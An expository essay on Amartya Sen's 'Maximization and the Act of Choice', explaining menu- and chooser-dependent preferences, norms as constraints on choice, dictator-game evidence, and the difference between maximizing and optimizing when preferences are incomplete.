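# Sen's "Maximization and the Act of Choice": how the chooser, the menu and incomplete preferences affect rational choice

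## Choice, preference and the 1993 argument that the paper builds on

*Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) is a paper on the theory of rational choice by Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics the following year. Sen gave it as the Frisch Memorial Lecture in Tokyo on 24 August 1995, and *Econometrica* published it in July 1997. It examines a view of choice that most of economics takes for granted, in which a person has preferences over results and picks the highest-ranked one available, and the act of choosing has no importance of its own.

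Sen gives two reasons for thinking that the act of choosing matters more than that. The first, which he calls "process significance", is that people may care how a result comes about, and in particular who did the choosing. The second, "decisional inescapability", is that someone may have to choose before she has finished working out how the options compare. He holds that a theory of maximizing behaviour can accommodate both, but that several regularities economists expect in choices will then need significant changes. He had laid much of the groundwork in a 1993 paper, where he attacked the usual reasons for expecting those regularities.

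### Menus, choice functions and preference relations

Suppose a woman has lunch at the same canteen every day, and the dishes vary. The set of dishes on offer on a given day is her menu, S. A choice function C is a rule that picks out, from every menu S she might face, a set C(S) of one or more dishes that she chooses or would be content to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these dishes as the options that a deliberating agent has not ruled out, so C(S) can contain three dishes even though she will eat only one.

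The chooser's choices may reflect a preference relation, R, where xRy means that she judges x to be at least as good as y. If she thinks curry is at least as good as soup, but not that soup is at least as good as curry, she strictly prefers the curry, written xPy. If she thinks soup and salad are each at least as good as the other, she is indifferent between them, written xIy. Now suppose the fish is healthier than the curry, the curry tastes better, and she has no settled view of how to weigh health against taste. Then neither xRy nor yRx holds, and the pair is unranked. She is not indifferent between the two dishes, because she has not judged them to be equally good.

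Nobody else can see her R, but anyone in the canteen can see what she eats. In the 1930s the economist Paul Samuelson began to work backwards from choices to preferences, an approach that economists call revealed preference theory. It needs choices from different menus to fit together, and economists have written down many conditions for the fit. The ones that matter most for Sen's argument are these:

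- Property α: if she chooses an option from a large menu, she also chooses it from any smaller menu that contains it. In symbols, if x ∈ C(S), T ⊆ S and x ∈ T, then x ∈ C(T). Having picked curry from curry, soup and salad, she still picks curry when the salad runs out.
- Property γ: if she chooses an option from each of several menus, she also chooses it from their union. For two menus, if x ∈ C(S) and x ∈ C(T), then x ∈ C(S ∪ T). Curry beats soup one day and salad the next, so she picks curry when all three are there.
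- The weak axiom of revealed preference, or WARP: if she chooses x and rejects y from one menu, she does not choose y and reject x from another menu that contains both. In symbols, if x ∈ C(S), y ∈ S and y ∉ C(S), then no menu T containing x and y has y ∈ C(T) and x ∉ C(T).

WARP has more than one version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a stronger form, which requires that if someone has chosen x from a menu containing y, she must include x among her choices whenever x is available and she chooses y. This is equivalent to property α together with a further condition, β, which requires that if she chooses two options together from a small menu, she chooses both or neither from any larger menu that contains it. Both versions of WARP are equivalent to α for someone who may face any menu and always chooses exactly one option.

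According to *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009), Sen proved in 1971 that a choice function C satisfies α and γ if and only if there is a single preference relation R such that, for every menu S, C(S) consists of the options in S that are at least as good as everything in S. The result assumes that the number of options is finite and that C covers every menu that can be formed from them.

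To prove the "if" half, let xRy whenever x ∈ C({x, y}). If she chooses x from S, then by α she also chooses it from every pair {x, y} with y in S, so x is at least as good as everything in S. Conversely, if x is at least as good as everything in S, she chooses x from each of those pairs. The pairs together make up S, so by γ x is in C(S). The "only if" half follows directly, because an option at least as good as everything on a menu is at least as good as everything on a part of it, and an option at least as good as everything on each of several menus is at least as good as everything in their union.

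Because C({x, y}) is never empty, the R constructed from it ranks every pair, including the fish and the curry. An economist who infers preferences from choices in this way will always find a complete ranking, even if the woman doesn't have one.

### The last apple

Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, point out that economists have used these conditions both as testable hypotheses about behaviour and as requirements that a person's choices must meet if she is to count as rational. Sen (1993) criticised their use as requirements in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, his presidential address to the Econometric Society. He objected to the word "internal". A condition such as α compares a person's choices only with one another, and Sen asked whether that comparison alone could ever show that somebody was being inconsistent.

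His best-known example, which Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, quote at length, takes place at a dinner table. One apple remains in the fruit basket. A guest can take it (y) or have nothing (x), and since she does not want to be the person who grabs the last apple, she has nothing. Had there been a second apple (z) in the basket, she would have taken one. Her choices are

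C({x, y}) = {x} and C({x, y, z}) = {y}.

Her choices violate α because she chooses y from the larger menu but not from the smaller one, which also contains y. They violate WARP because she chooses x and rejects y from {x, y}, but chooses y and rejects x from {x, y, z}. No single relation R over x, y and z can produce both choices by picking out the best options, because y would have to be at least as good as x for her to choose it from the larger menu, but not at least as good as x for her to reject it from the smaller one. α and WARP still fail if one reads C as the set of acceptable options and writes the second choice as {y, z} because either apple would do.

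Yet the guest's choices make sense. She likes apples and has good manners, and anyone who knew this could have predicted what she chose both times. Her choices are puzzling only to an observer who sees the two lines of symbols without knowing what x, y and z stand for.

Two acts cannot contradict each other in the way two statements can. Taking nothing on one occasion and an apple on another are inconsistent only if one reads them as expressing judgements, such as "nothing is better than this apple" and "this apple is better than nothing". To tell whether that reading is right, one has to know something about what the guest is trying to do. Sen therefore concludes that the idea of internal consistency is "essentially confused", and that one cannot tell whether a choice function is consistent without referring to something outside it, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

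### The invitation to tea

In Sen's other main example, the added option changes what the chooser knows. A distant acquaintance invites someone to tea, and she prefers that to staying at home. If the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, she stays at home, because she has learnt something about her host from the menu. Sen calls this the menu's "epistemic value". Here C({tea, home}) = {tea} and C({tea, home, cocaine}) = {home}, so α fails again, since she chooses home from the larger menu and not from the smaller.

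Bossert and Suzumura show how an ordinary, unchanging ranking of outcomes can produce this. Suppose the person ranks four outcomes from best to worst: tea in a house without cocaine, staying at home, tea in a house with cocaine, and taking cocaine. When the invitation mentions only tea, accepting could lead to tea in either kind of house, and she may think the gamble worth taking. When it also mentions cocaine, accepting tea can lead only to tea in a house with cocaine, which she ranks below staying at home.

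Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave examples of this sort before Sen's paper, in a 1957 book on game theory. In one, a diner orders fish when the waiter offers steak or fish, but switches to steak on hearing that there are also snails and frogs' legs. In his experience, only good restaurants serve those, and only good restaurants can cook a steak well. In another, an arbitrator divides gains between two parties and considers how far each falls short of the most it could have got. Removing some options that nobody was going to pick may lower one party's best possible result to exactly what the arbitrator had awarded it. That party then no longer falls short, but the other still does, so the arbitrator changes the award.

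Bhattacharyya and colleagues sort the four cases into two kinds, and the sorting affects how much each case proves. The diner wants good steak and the tea guest wants respectable company, aims that one can state without mentioning a menu. Their information varies with the menu. A defender of α can fairly answer that these people face different prospects on the two occasions, and that nobody meant the condition to apply across a change in what the chooser believes. That answer doesn't work for the apple, because the guest knows everything relevant both times. Her rule is to leave the last one, which one cannot state without referring to what else is in the basket. The arbitrator's rule is like hers. If the tea example were the only one, one might treat Sen's argument as being about choice with imperfect information.

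### Describing the options differently

In the apple example, "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different acts. If they count as different options, the guest never reverses her choice, and α is preserved. But if every option is defined by its menu, no option ever appears on two menus, and α holds for everybody, including a person who picks at random. *Intentional apple-choice behaviors* (Jullien, 2013) quotes Sen calling definitions of this kind "quite hopeless" for comparing choices across menus, because the description changes exactly when the menu does.

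A more careful version of the reply separates only cases that differ in a relevant way. Bhattacharyya and colleagues build a general framework on this idea. Taking an apple from a basket of two and taking one from a basket of five would count as the same option, while taking the only apple would count as a different one, so choices can again violate α. Bossert and Suzumura leave the options unchanged and represent the norm separately, as a list of pairs, each made up of a menu and an option the norm forbids on that menu. For the dinner party, the list has one entry, the apple y on the menu {x, y}. If the guest's choice only has to be at least as good as every option the norm permits, a single relation that ranks apples above nothing explains all her choices.

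Both constructions work, so Sen's examples do not rule out modelling choice by preference. But the modeller has to decide which differences are relevant, or what goes on the list, and this cannot be determined from the choices alone. A modeller who could write any norm could forbid every option that a person ever passed over, and any behaviour would then count as rational. The modeller therefore needs independent knowledge of what the person cares about or which rules she accepts, which is the outside reference Sen said was unavoidable. Bhattacharyya and colleagues likewise conclude that their own framework removes the inconsistency from the examples but does not refute his basic argument.

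In a companion essay, *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?* (2012), Sen answers yes to the title question but grants that there are still practical reasons for using internal consistency conditions. In his view, α is reasonable for a person whose aims justify it, and an economist who imposes it should explain those aims. Sen also had a technical reason to see what could be proved without any such condition. Kenneth Arrow's General Possibility Theorem, the founding result of social choice theory, shows that no method of combining individual rankings into a social one can meet a few seemingly mild requirements at once. Some critics blamed the requirement that society's choices be consistent in the way a rational individual's would be. The main formal result of Sen's 1993 paper extends the theorem by showing that the impossibility remains even when no internal consistency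 is imposed on social choice.

### From 1993 to 1997

Sen's 1993 argument mainly shows that a violation of α or WARP is not by itself evidence of irrationality. It leaves open how a theory could accommodate the polite guest, and the 1997 paper supplies much of such a theory. Sen now lets preferences depend on who is choosing as well as on what else is on the menu, and he defines exactly what it means for preferences to be independent of the menu. He treats rules like the guest's as constraints that people impose on themselves, and asks when a preference relation could reproduce their effects.

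The paper also deals with incomplete preferences. The guest knew what she wanted on each occasion, but the woman in the canteen cannot rank the fish against the curry, and she still has to eat. Sen develops a theory of choice for such cases, in which she need only take an option if she prefers nothing else on the menu to it. He says in a footnote that his subject is choice behaviour and not normative choice theory, so the theorems concern which patterns of choice a maximizing person can produce. The examples, however, also assume that the people in them are behaving sensibly.

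## How the chooser and the menu enter preferences

Sen explains process significance with the example of a guest at a garden party who sees which chair is the most comfortable. She is delighted if the host leads her to it, but takes a plainer one if the guests may sit where they like. Anyone who records only where she sits, and not who chose the seat, will find that she sometimes wants the most comfortable chair and sometimes doesn't.

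The puzzle comes from leaving too much out of the description of the results. A culmination outcome is the end result alone, here who sits in which chair. A comprehensive outcome also includes how that result came about, in particular who chose it. The guest reaches the same culmination outcome whether the host puts her in the best chair or she dashes for it, but she can rank being put there above sitting in the plain chair and dashing there below it. She is still maximizing, but over comprehensive outcomes.

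Sen gives four reasons she might not take the best chair. She may want a reputation for being considerate, which will benefit her later. She may think it morally wrong to take the chair when others want it too. She may dislike the looks she would get on the way to it, so that choosing it directly lowers her well-being. Or she may just be following a rule of polite behaviour, without thinking about these reasons.

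Only the concern for reputation fits the standard theory of self-interest as it stands. A guest with that motive cares only about end results, and gives up a good chair today for better results on other days. A guest who dislikes the looks others give her is self-interested too, but her well-being depends on how she got the chair, whereas standard consumer theory makes it depend on what she consumes. Morality and convention may lead a guest to act against her own well-being. An observer can't tell from one afternoon's seating which motive a guest has, but the motives lead to different choices in other situations. For example, a guest who cares only about her reputation takes the good chair if nobody will ever find out.

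### The last mango

To let preferences vary with the act of choice, Sen attaches two labels to the preference relation. Write x R^{j,S} y to mean that a person judges x to be at least as good as y when j does the choosing and S is the menu. Suppose she likes mangoes better than apples but will not take the last mango. There are plenty of apples, so a can stand for any of them. Let S = {m₁, a} be a basket with one mango and T = {m₁, m₂, a} a basket with two. If i is the woman herself and h is her host, then

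- a P^{i,S} m₁: choosing for herself, she prefers an apple to the only mango.
- m₁ P^{i,T} a: choosing for herself when there are two mangoes, she prefers a mango.
- m₁ P^{h,S} a: if the host does the choosing, she would rather be given the only mango than an apple.

Her preference is menu-dependent, because it reverses when a second mango appears, and chooser-dependent, because it reverses when the host takes over.

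Her choices violate α in the same way as those of the guest with the last apple, and they also violate γ. She chooses the apple from both {m₁, a} and {m₂, a}, so γ requires her to choose it from their union, T, but she takes a mango from T.

Sen separates such cases from the framing effects that psychologists study. In a framing effect, people respond differently to two descriptions of the same decision, as when a treatment looks better described by its 90% survival rate than by its 10% death rate. That is hard to defend, because only the words have changed. Removing the second mango changes the decision itself, because taking the remaining one leaves none for anybody else.

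Menu dependence can also arise for reasons other than good manners. Bossert and Suzumura recount another of Sen's examples, in which a government bans every newspaper except its own. A reader who might well have chosen the government's paper when all the others were available may refuse to buy it once it is the only one left.

### Menu-independent preferences and menu-independent choices

A person's preferences are menu-independent if a single relation R^X, defined over the set X of all options, gives her ranking on every menu. Her ranking of the options in a menu S is then R^X with everything outside S left out. Her choices are menu-independent if some single relation reproduces them on every menu, even if it isn't her actual preference relation.

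If somebody picks the best options according to menu-independent preferences, her choices are menu-independent too, since R^X reproduces them. The converse is false. Suppose a person facing {x, y, z} ranks x first, y second and z third. She still ranks x first when facing {x, y} or {x, z}, but prefers z to y when facing {y, z}. Her preferences are menu-dependent because her ranking of y and z reverses. Yet she chooses x whenever it is available and z from {y, z}, just like someone who always ranks x above z and z above y. Her choices don't reveal the reversal because y and z both rank below x on the large menu. By the 1971 result, the choices of a person who may face any menu are menu-independent exactly when they satisfy both α and γ, so they can satisfy these conditions even when her preferences change with the menu.

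### Rules of conduct as constraints

There is another way to describe the woman with the mango. One could say that her preferences never change and that she always likes mangoes better, but that she has a rule against taking the last one. Sen represents such a rule by a permissible set K(S), the part of the menu that her own rules leave open. She then chooses from that part according to her preferences:

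C(S) = M(K(S), R),

where M picks out the options to which she strictly prefers nothing else in the set. With one mango in the basket, K({m₁, a}) = {a}, and she takes an apple. With two, K(T) = T, and she takes a mango.

Sen's Theorem 6.1 shows that, for any single menu, a constraint can be replaced by an as-if preference that yields the same choice. This preference keeps the person's ranking of the permissible options and places every permissible option strictly above every forbidden one. A forbidden option is then never chosen, because the menu always contains something better. Only another permissible option can be better than a permissible one, and the ranking among those is unchanged. An unconstrained maximizer with the as-if preference therefore picks exactly what the constrained person picks.

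By Theorem 6.2, there may be no single as-if preference that does this for all menus. The mango example proves this, because she takes only the apple from {m₁, a}, and an as-if relation that reproduces that choice must rank the apple strictly above m₁. But then m₁ cannot be a maximal choice from T, which also contains the apple, even though she does choose m₁ from T, or would be content to. An economist who wants to do without constraints therefore has to let the as-if preference vary with the menu.

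Sen thinks it matters whether a person is following her preferences or restraining them, even when an as-if preference reproduces her choices. The as-if preference is a device for reproducing those choices, and it need not reflect what she wants or why she acts.

In a simple fruit-passing game, Ann and Ben both prefer mangoes to apples, but neither will take the last mango. The host passes round a basket with one mango and two apples.

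1. Ann sees {mango, apple}. Her rule leaves only the apples open, so she takes one and passes the basket on.
2. Ben sees one mango and one apple. He has the same rule, so he takes the apple.
3. The mango comes back to the host, who puts it on Ann's plate. She is very pleased.

If Ann and Ben had followed their tastes alone, Ann would have taken the mango at the first move. An as-if preference for apples explains the first two moves, but it doesn't explain Ann's pleasure at the third, and it wrongly implies that nobody would have minded if the host had thrown the mango away. If the host now sends round two mangoes and an apple, Ann takes a mango, although the as-if preference predicts that she will take the apple. Ben, left with one mango and the apple, takes the apple.

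### Is the last mango a different option?

Counting the last apple as a different option from one apple of two preserved α, and the same redescription works for the mango. If a woman ranks one of several mangoes first, an apple second and the last mango third, that ordinary ranking explains everything she takes from the basket. Adding "a mango the host gave me" as a separate option also accounts for the host's role.

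Sen again answers that the axioms become empty if descriptions always include the menu. He concedes that a fuller description is sometimes harmless, as in a story told by Ragnar Frisch, the Norwegian economist after whom the lecture is named. Frisch and his wife have two different cakes for dessert, and she holds out the tray for him to choose. He knows which one he would enjoy more, but he wants to know which one she prefers so that he can take the other. If the results are described as who eats which cake, Frisch has an ordinary preference for the result in which his wife gets her favourite. Who eats which cake is still a culmination outcome. The garden chair can't be handled this way, because who sits where is the same whether the guest or the host chose the chair.

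John Broome looked for a middle course between redescribing every option and redescribing none. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) sets out Broome's argument through the example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home, so his preferences are circular. Maurice explains that staying at home would make him look like a coward if he had turned down mountaineering, but not if he had turned down Rome. If staying at home counts as a different option in each case, the circle disappears. But anyone with circular preferences could redescribe their options this way, and the requirement that preferences be transitive would then rule out nothing.

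Broome proposes to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Leaving nothing for the other guests seems a good enough reason to distinguish taking the last mango from taking one of two, but the colour of the fruit bowl does not. This keeps α and transitivity from being empty, but it requires someone to decide which differences it is rational to care about. That is a judgement about the content of a person's preferences rather than their consistency. Broome draws this conclusion himself, against those followers of Hume who think rationality only requires preferences to be consistent with one another.

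James Dreier, whose reply Mamou also discusses, would leave the judgement to Maurice. His preferences are rational if he really cares how staying at home compares with the particular alternative he turned down, but not if he simply hadn't noticed that they were circular. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that an outcome should specify everything that matters to the agent. He sees no good reason to start from a list of material goods, so he rejects the idea that including these other concerns *re*describes the outcome.

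Schwarz's point is fair against anyone who treats "a mango" as the natural description and "the last mango" as a trick. It is a weaker objection to Sen, because his comprehensive outcomes are themselves richer descriptions. Sen objects to economists who state α for baskets of goods and then defend it with descriptions that include much more than goods. The mango example suggests that the same axiom can't both restrict what people buy and be satisfied by the polite guest.

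### Putting the norm into the theory

Bossert and Suzumura build a complete theory on their list of forbidden choices. Let A(S) be the set of options in S that the norm does not forbid, which must never be empty. A choice function is norm-conditionally rationalizable if there is a single relation R such that, for every menu S, the chosen set C(S) consists of the options in A(S) that R ranks at least as good as everything in A(S). A relation that ranks the mangoes equal, and both above the apple, rationalizes the choices of the woman with the mango in this sense.

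Bossert and Suzumura also find a test that uses only her choices and the norm. Say that x is revealed at least as good as y if she chose x from some menu on which the norm also permitted y. Their first theorem is that a suitable R exists if and only if she always chooses any permitted option that is revealed at least as good as every permitted option on the menu. This condition is necessary because any R that explains her choices must agree with every revealed preference, so such an option must be among the best permitted ones. It is sufficient because, when it holds, the revealed relation itself can serve as R. A stronger test, which also counts preferences revealed through a chain of other options, determines whether R can be transitive.

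So once the norm is fixed, the theory rules out some patterns of choice. Suppose the woman takes an apple when there are two mangoes but would be happy with any mango when there are three. Her rule against taking the last mango forbids nothing on either menu, so it can't explain the difference. She fails the test because her choice from the larger menu reveals each mango to be at least as good as everything in the basket, which means she should also have been willing to take a mango from the smaller one.

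The norm still has to come from outside the theory. Yamamori (2013), in *Norm Based Rationalization and the uniqueness of External Norm*, asks when only one norm fits a person's choices. The answer is little help in discovering her norm from her behaviour. A norm that forbids every option she does not choose always fits, so if only one norm fits, it must be that one, and her preferences then explain none of her choices.

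Economists have therefore also studied particular rules, an approach that Nick Baigent recommends in *Choice, norms and revealed preference*. He and Wulf Gaertner had earlier worked out the consequences of never choosing a piece that is larger than all the others. Bossert and Suzumura point out that such a rule is narrow. If the basket holds one apple and one orange, politeness gives a guest who prefers apples no reason to take the orange, because everyone else at the table may prefer oranges.

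### Adding the option to take

List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, tested whether real choices depend on the menu in this way by varying almost nothing but the menu. Undergraduates at the University of Maryland sat in two separate rooms and had no contact with each other. Everyone received $5, and those in one room, the "dictators", received another $5. In the baseline version, a dictator could give an anonymous partner in the other room anything from nothing to $5, in steps of 50 cents. A second group of dictators had the same options plus the option of taking $1 from the partner. A third group could take up to $5. Each person took part in only one version.

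| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Number who gave money | Mean transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 17 (71%) | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 16 (35%) | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 5 (10%) | –$2.48 |

The falls from 71% to 35% and then to 10% were both statistically significant. Under the usual economic models of generosity, which assume a fixed preference over how the money ends up divided, neither fall should have happened. A dictator who gives a dollar when she could give nothing thinks that her partner would otherwise have too little, so being able to leave him with even less should not tempt her.

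The results are weaker evidence against α itself. α allows a dictator to switch from giving to taking, because taking was not on the smaller menu, but it forbids a switch from giving a dollar to giving nothing. List's averages imply that roughly ten of the 46 dictators took the dollar, so about twenty, or 43%, neither gave nor took. In the baseline, seven of the 24 dictators, or 29%, gave nothing. The difference is in the direction menu dependence predicts, but with groups this small it could easily be due to chance.

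List explains the results by social norms. Giving nothing looks entirely selfish when it is the least generous option, but it looks like restraint when one could have taken $5. He adds that his experiment can't identify the exact mechanism. A final version, in which both sides first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour, suggests that ideas about what is proper play a part. The 47 dictators could again take up to $5, but only 13 took money, and 66% neither gave nor took any.

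In *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, Abraham and Krčál (2026) repeated the comparison with students in Brno and found a smaller effect. The share who gave fell from 64% to 42% when taking was allowed, a drop just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). When recipients had chosen to enter the game rather than being entered at random, the share fell only from 50% to 43%, but the study was too small to establish that the two falls really differ.

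They also asked the dictators what they thought their partners expected. When dictators could only give, they thought their partners expected to receive about 25 units of the experiment's currency on average. When taking was allowed, they thought their partners expected to lose about 17. The menu changed the dictators' beliefs as well as their options, so part of the effect may resemble the invitation to tea more than the last mango.

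## Choosing without a complete ranking

The woman with the mango could always rank the fruit in front of her, though her ranking changed with the basket. Sen's other reason for taking the act of choice seriously is decisional inescapability. People sometimes have to choose even when they cannot rank everything on the menu. His example is Buridan's ass, the donkey in an old philosophical story that starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which to eat.

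In many tellings of the story, the donkey is indifferent between the haystacks. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) thinks this makes the donkey more foolish than it needs to be, because an indifferent donkey loses nothing by eating either stack. He supposes instead that one stack was probably better, but the donkey couldn't work out which and died waiting to identify the best option.

It didn't need the best option, only one that nothing else on the menu beat. Sen defines the two ideas separately:

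- The optimal set, B(S, R) = {x ∈ S : xRy for every y ∈ S}, contains the options that are at least as good as everything on the menu.
- The maximal set, M(S, R) = {x ∈ S : yPx for no y ∈ S}, contains the options to which nothing on the menu is strictly preferred.

The donkey's menu is {left, right, starve}. The donkey ranks each haystack above starving but does not rank the haystacks against each other. Neither stack is at least as good as the other, so B, the set of best options, is empty. Nothing on the menu is better than either stack, so M, the set of maximal options, is {left, right}. Sen distinguishes optimizing (choosing from B) from maximizing (choosing from M), though many economists use the terms interchangeably. He holds that a rational chooser only has to maximize.

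### Tentative and assertive incompleteness

The donkey's ranking is tentatively incomplete, in Sen's terms, because more information or more thought would settle it. But the donkey has to act on what it knows now, so telling it to find out more doesn't solve its problem.

Other rankings stay incomplete however long one thinks. In the lecture, a man called Ashraf learns that a terrorist group plans to destroy the ancient city of Nineveh, without killing anyone, and to kill a thousand people somewhere else. He can prevent only one of these attacks. After careful thought he concludes that neither saving the city nor saving the people is at least as good as the other. Sen calls this assertive incompleteness.

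He can still rank many other options. For example, he would let Nineveh be destroyed rather than the whole of Syria. If his menu contains the two original options and several much worse ones, only the original two are maximal, and Sen thinks he can sensibly choose either.

Sen argues that anyone who infers that saving the people is at least as good as saving the city, just because saving the city isn't better, must give a reason. He doesn't accept the convenience of a complete ranking as a reason to believe there is one. He also doesn't think the difficulty is the lack of a common unit for lives and monuments, because someone who loves bananas and hates apples can choose the banana without measuring both on a single scale.

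A person may not know which kind of incompleteness her ranking has, because she can't tell whether another hour's thought would settle the matter. She doesn't need to know this to choose now, because the maximal set depends only on which options she currently ranks above which others.

### When the two sets coincide

Theorems 5.1 to 5.5 of the 1997 paper cover how optimizing and maximizing are related. An optimal option is always maximal, because if x is at least as good as everything on the menu, nothing there can be strictly better than x. The haystack example shows that a maximal option need not be optimal. But if the ranking is complete, every maximal option is also optimal, because an option that nothing beats must then be at least as good as everything else.

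A finite menu always has a maximal option if strict preference is acyclic, meaning that no chain of strict preferences leads back to where it started. Someone who starts at any option and keeps moving to a better one never returns to an earlier option, so they must eventually reach an option with none better. If the menu is {x, y, z} and the preferences form a cycle, with xPy, yPz and zPx, every option is worse than another and M is empty. Acyclicity doesn't guarantee an optimal option, because a menu of two unranked options has none.

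The two sets can also coincide when the ranking is incomplete. If the canteen adds a dish that the woman prefers to both the fish and the curry, it is the only optimal option and the only maximal one. More generally, if R is transitive and the menu has an optimal option, B and M are equal. Let b be optimal and m maximal. Then b is at least as good as m but, because m is maximal, not strictly better, so the two are equally good. Since b is at least as good as everything else on the menu, m is too, by transitivity. In *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* (2015), Seamus Bradley proves the same result and concludes that one can do without optimality. If a chooser's preferences are transitive, her maximal options are exactly her optimal ones whenever she has any, and she still has maximal options to choose from when nothing is optimal.

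If preferences are not transitive, the set of best options, B, can differ from the set of maximal options, M, even when a best option exists. Suppose a diner judges soup (x) and salad (y) equally good, and salad and omelette (z) equally good, but has not ranked soup against omelette. Only salad is at least as good as every dish, so B = {y}. No dish is strictly better than another, so M = {x, y, z}.

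Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, thinks maximality gives the wrong result for some intransitive rankings. In his example, a teacher has only a rough range of marks for each pupil in maths and English. She ranks Ann above Bob, who is clearly worse at maths and about level in English. She ranks Bob and Carol equal, because each is better at one subject. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, so she leaves them unranked. Ann and Carol are then maximal and Bob is not, even though she judged Bob and Carol equal. Bradley's alternative, "strong maximality", removes every option ranked below another, then any option ranked equal to a removed one, and so on, which leaves only Ann.

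The formal point is right, but the example depends on ranking Bob and Carol as equal. Each is better at one subject, just as the fish is healthier and the curry tastier, so it seems more natural to leave them unranked. The teacher's ranking is then transitive, and Bradley's rule and Sen's always agree on transitive rankings.

### Treating unranked options as equally good

Any maximizer's choices can be reproduced by an optimizer with a different preference relation. Keep every judgement in R and declare every unranked pair equally good. This gives the completed extension R⁺, in which x R⁺ y holds whenever y is not strictly preferred to x. An option is optimal under R⁺ if nothing on the menu is strictly preferred to it, which is exactly what makes it maximal under R. So for every menu S,

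B(S, R⁺) = M(S, R).

By the 1971 result, a maximizer's choices therefore satisfy α and γ, even when her preferences are incomplete.

The reverse doesn't hold, because some optimizing choices have no maximizing counterpart. The simplest case is an unranked pair. An optimizer chooses nothing from it, but a maximizer can always choose from a pair, since two options can't each be strictly better than the other. The soup example shows that the reverse can fail even when the optimizer can choose. The optimizer there accepts only salad from the full menu, but either dish from {soup, salad} and either from {salad, omelette}. For a maximizer to reject soup from the full menu, salad or omelette must be better than soup. It can't be salad, because soup is acceptable from {soup, salad}, so it must be omelette. By the same reasoning, soup must be better than omelette, which is a contradiction. The mismatch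 arises only because the optimizer can't choose from {soup, omelette}. Someone who has an optimal option on every menu has a complete ranking, so both rules give her the same choices.

Sen warns against reading R⁺ as what the person really prefers. That reading would mean that Ashraf thinks the loss of Nineveh is exactly as bad as a thousand deaths, a judgement he has considered and rejected. It would also mean that the donkey has finished comparing the haystacks, when it has not.

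Suppose the canteen offers a free bread roll with the curry, and the woman prefers curry with a roll to curry without. If she had thought the fish and the plain curry equally good, the roll should make the curry better than the fish. But if she couldn't rank them, the roll may well not settle how to weigh health against taste, and then the fish is still unranked against both versions of the curry. R⁺ ranks the fish equal to both, although one is strictly better than the other, so R⁺ isn't transitive even though her own ranking is. Her choices also violate β, because she accepts either the fish or the plain curry when those are the only dishes, but once curry with a roll is available she still accepts the fish and rejects the plain curry.

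Some philosophers think that "unranked" covers two different situations. Ruth Chang argues that two options can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par", and James Griffin calls a similar relation rough equality. Qizilbash (2002) analyses this relation formally in *Rationality, Comparability and Maximization* and uses it to distinguish two senses of "at least as good as". If the phrase can include being on a par, two such options are each at least as good as the other, and both could count as optimal. In Sen's sense, neither is at least as good as the other, so the pair is unranked. The maximal set is the same in both cases because neither option is better, so parity affects how we describe the woman's view of her lunch but not what a maximizer may eat.

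### Settling for enough

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that people often set a target and accept an option that meets it, instead of looking for the best one. He called this satisficing. Sen thinks satisficing is an alternative only to optimizing, though economists usually present it as an alternative to maximizing. In Sen's example, a businessman is willing to settle for a profit of either $1 million or $1.01 million.

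Suppose the businessman ranks every option that meets his target above every option that doesn't, but doesn't rank the options that meet it against one another. If at least one option meets the target, the maximal options are exactly those that meet it.

This reading is less convincing as a description of the businessman. The two options differ only in profit, so if he wants more money and can see both figures, he prefers $1.01 million, and $1 million is not maximal. The reading works better if the options include more than the profit. He may well be unable to rank $1 million today against $1.01 million after another fortnight of negotiation. But a satisficer often hasn't seen the better offer, because he looks at offers one at a time and stops at the first good one. In that case, the maximal set of the offers he has seen can't explain why he stopped looking.

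The difference also matters for the economics of markets. Qizilbash's (2005) *Incommensurability and the First Fundamental Welfare Theorem* uses Sen's account of maximization to prove a result much like the standard theorem that a competitive market leaves no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. The proof also requires local insatiability, meaning that a person can always find something slightly different that she would prefer. Incomplete preferences can meet this condition, but a satisficer who leaves all satisfactory options unranked does not, because once she has enough there is nothing she prefers.

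### Isaac Levi's objection

The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that maximality permits choices no rational person should make. Suppose three options score as follows on two values, and the chooser regards every weighting of the values as permissible.

| Option | First value | Second value | Total, with weight w on the first value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 10w |
| b | 0 | 10 | 10(1 – w) |
| c | 4 | 4 | 4 |

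She prefers one option to another only if it scores higher on every weighting. Option c beats a when w is below 0.4 and beats b when w is above 0.6, while a beats b when w is above 0.5. No option beats another on every weighting, so every pair is unranked and all three options are maximal. But c is never the best, because w would have to be both below 0.4 and above 0.6 for c to beat both a and b.

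Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, makes this objection using bets with indeterminate probabilities, and names Sen among those whose rule he considers too permissive. He requires a rational choice to be best on at least one permissible evaluation, which he calls E-admissibility. This condition allows a and b but not c. If c scored 6 on each value instead of 4, it would be best for every w between 0.4 and 0.6, and Levi would allow it. Maximality allows c at either score, because it only compares options in pairs, and the pairs are unranked in both cases. Levi thinks a theory of rational choice should reflect the difference between the two cases.

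Levi's *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (2006) gives a political example. George wants to continue the Iraq War, Tony wants to withdraw immediately, and both rank a phased withdrawal second. If both men value the phased withdrawal at less than the midpoint between their worst and best options, no weighted average of their valuations ranks it first. It is still maximal, and Levi regards allowing it as an example of weakening standards until they become intolerable.

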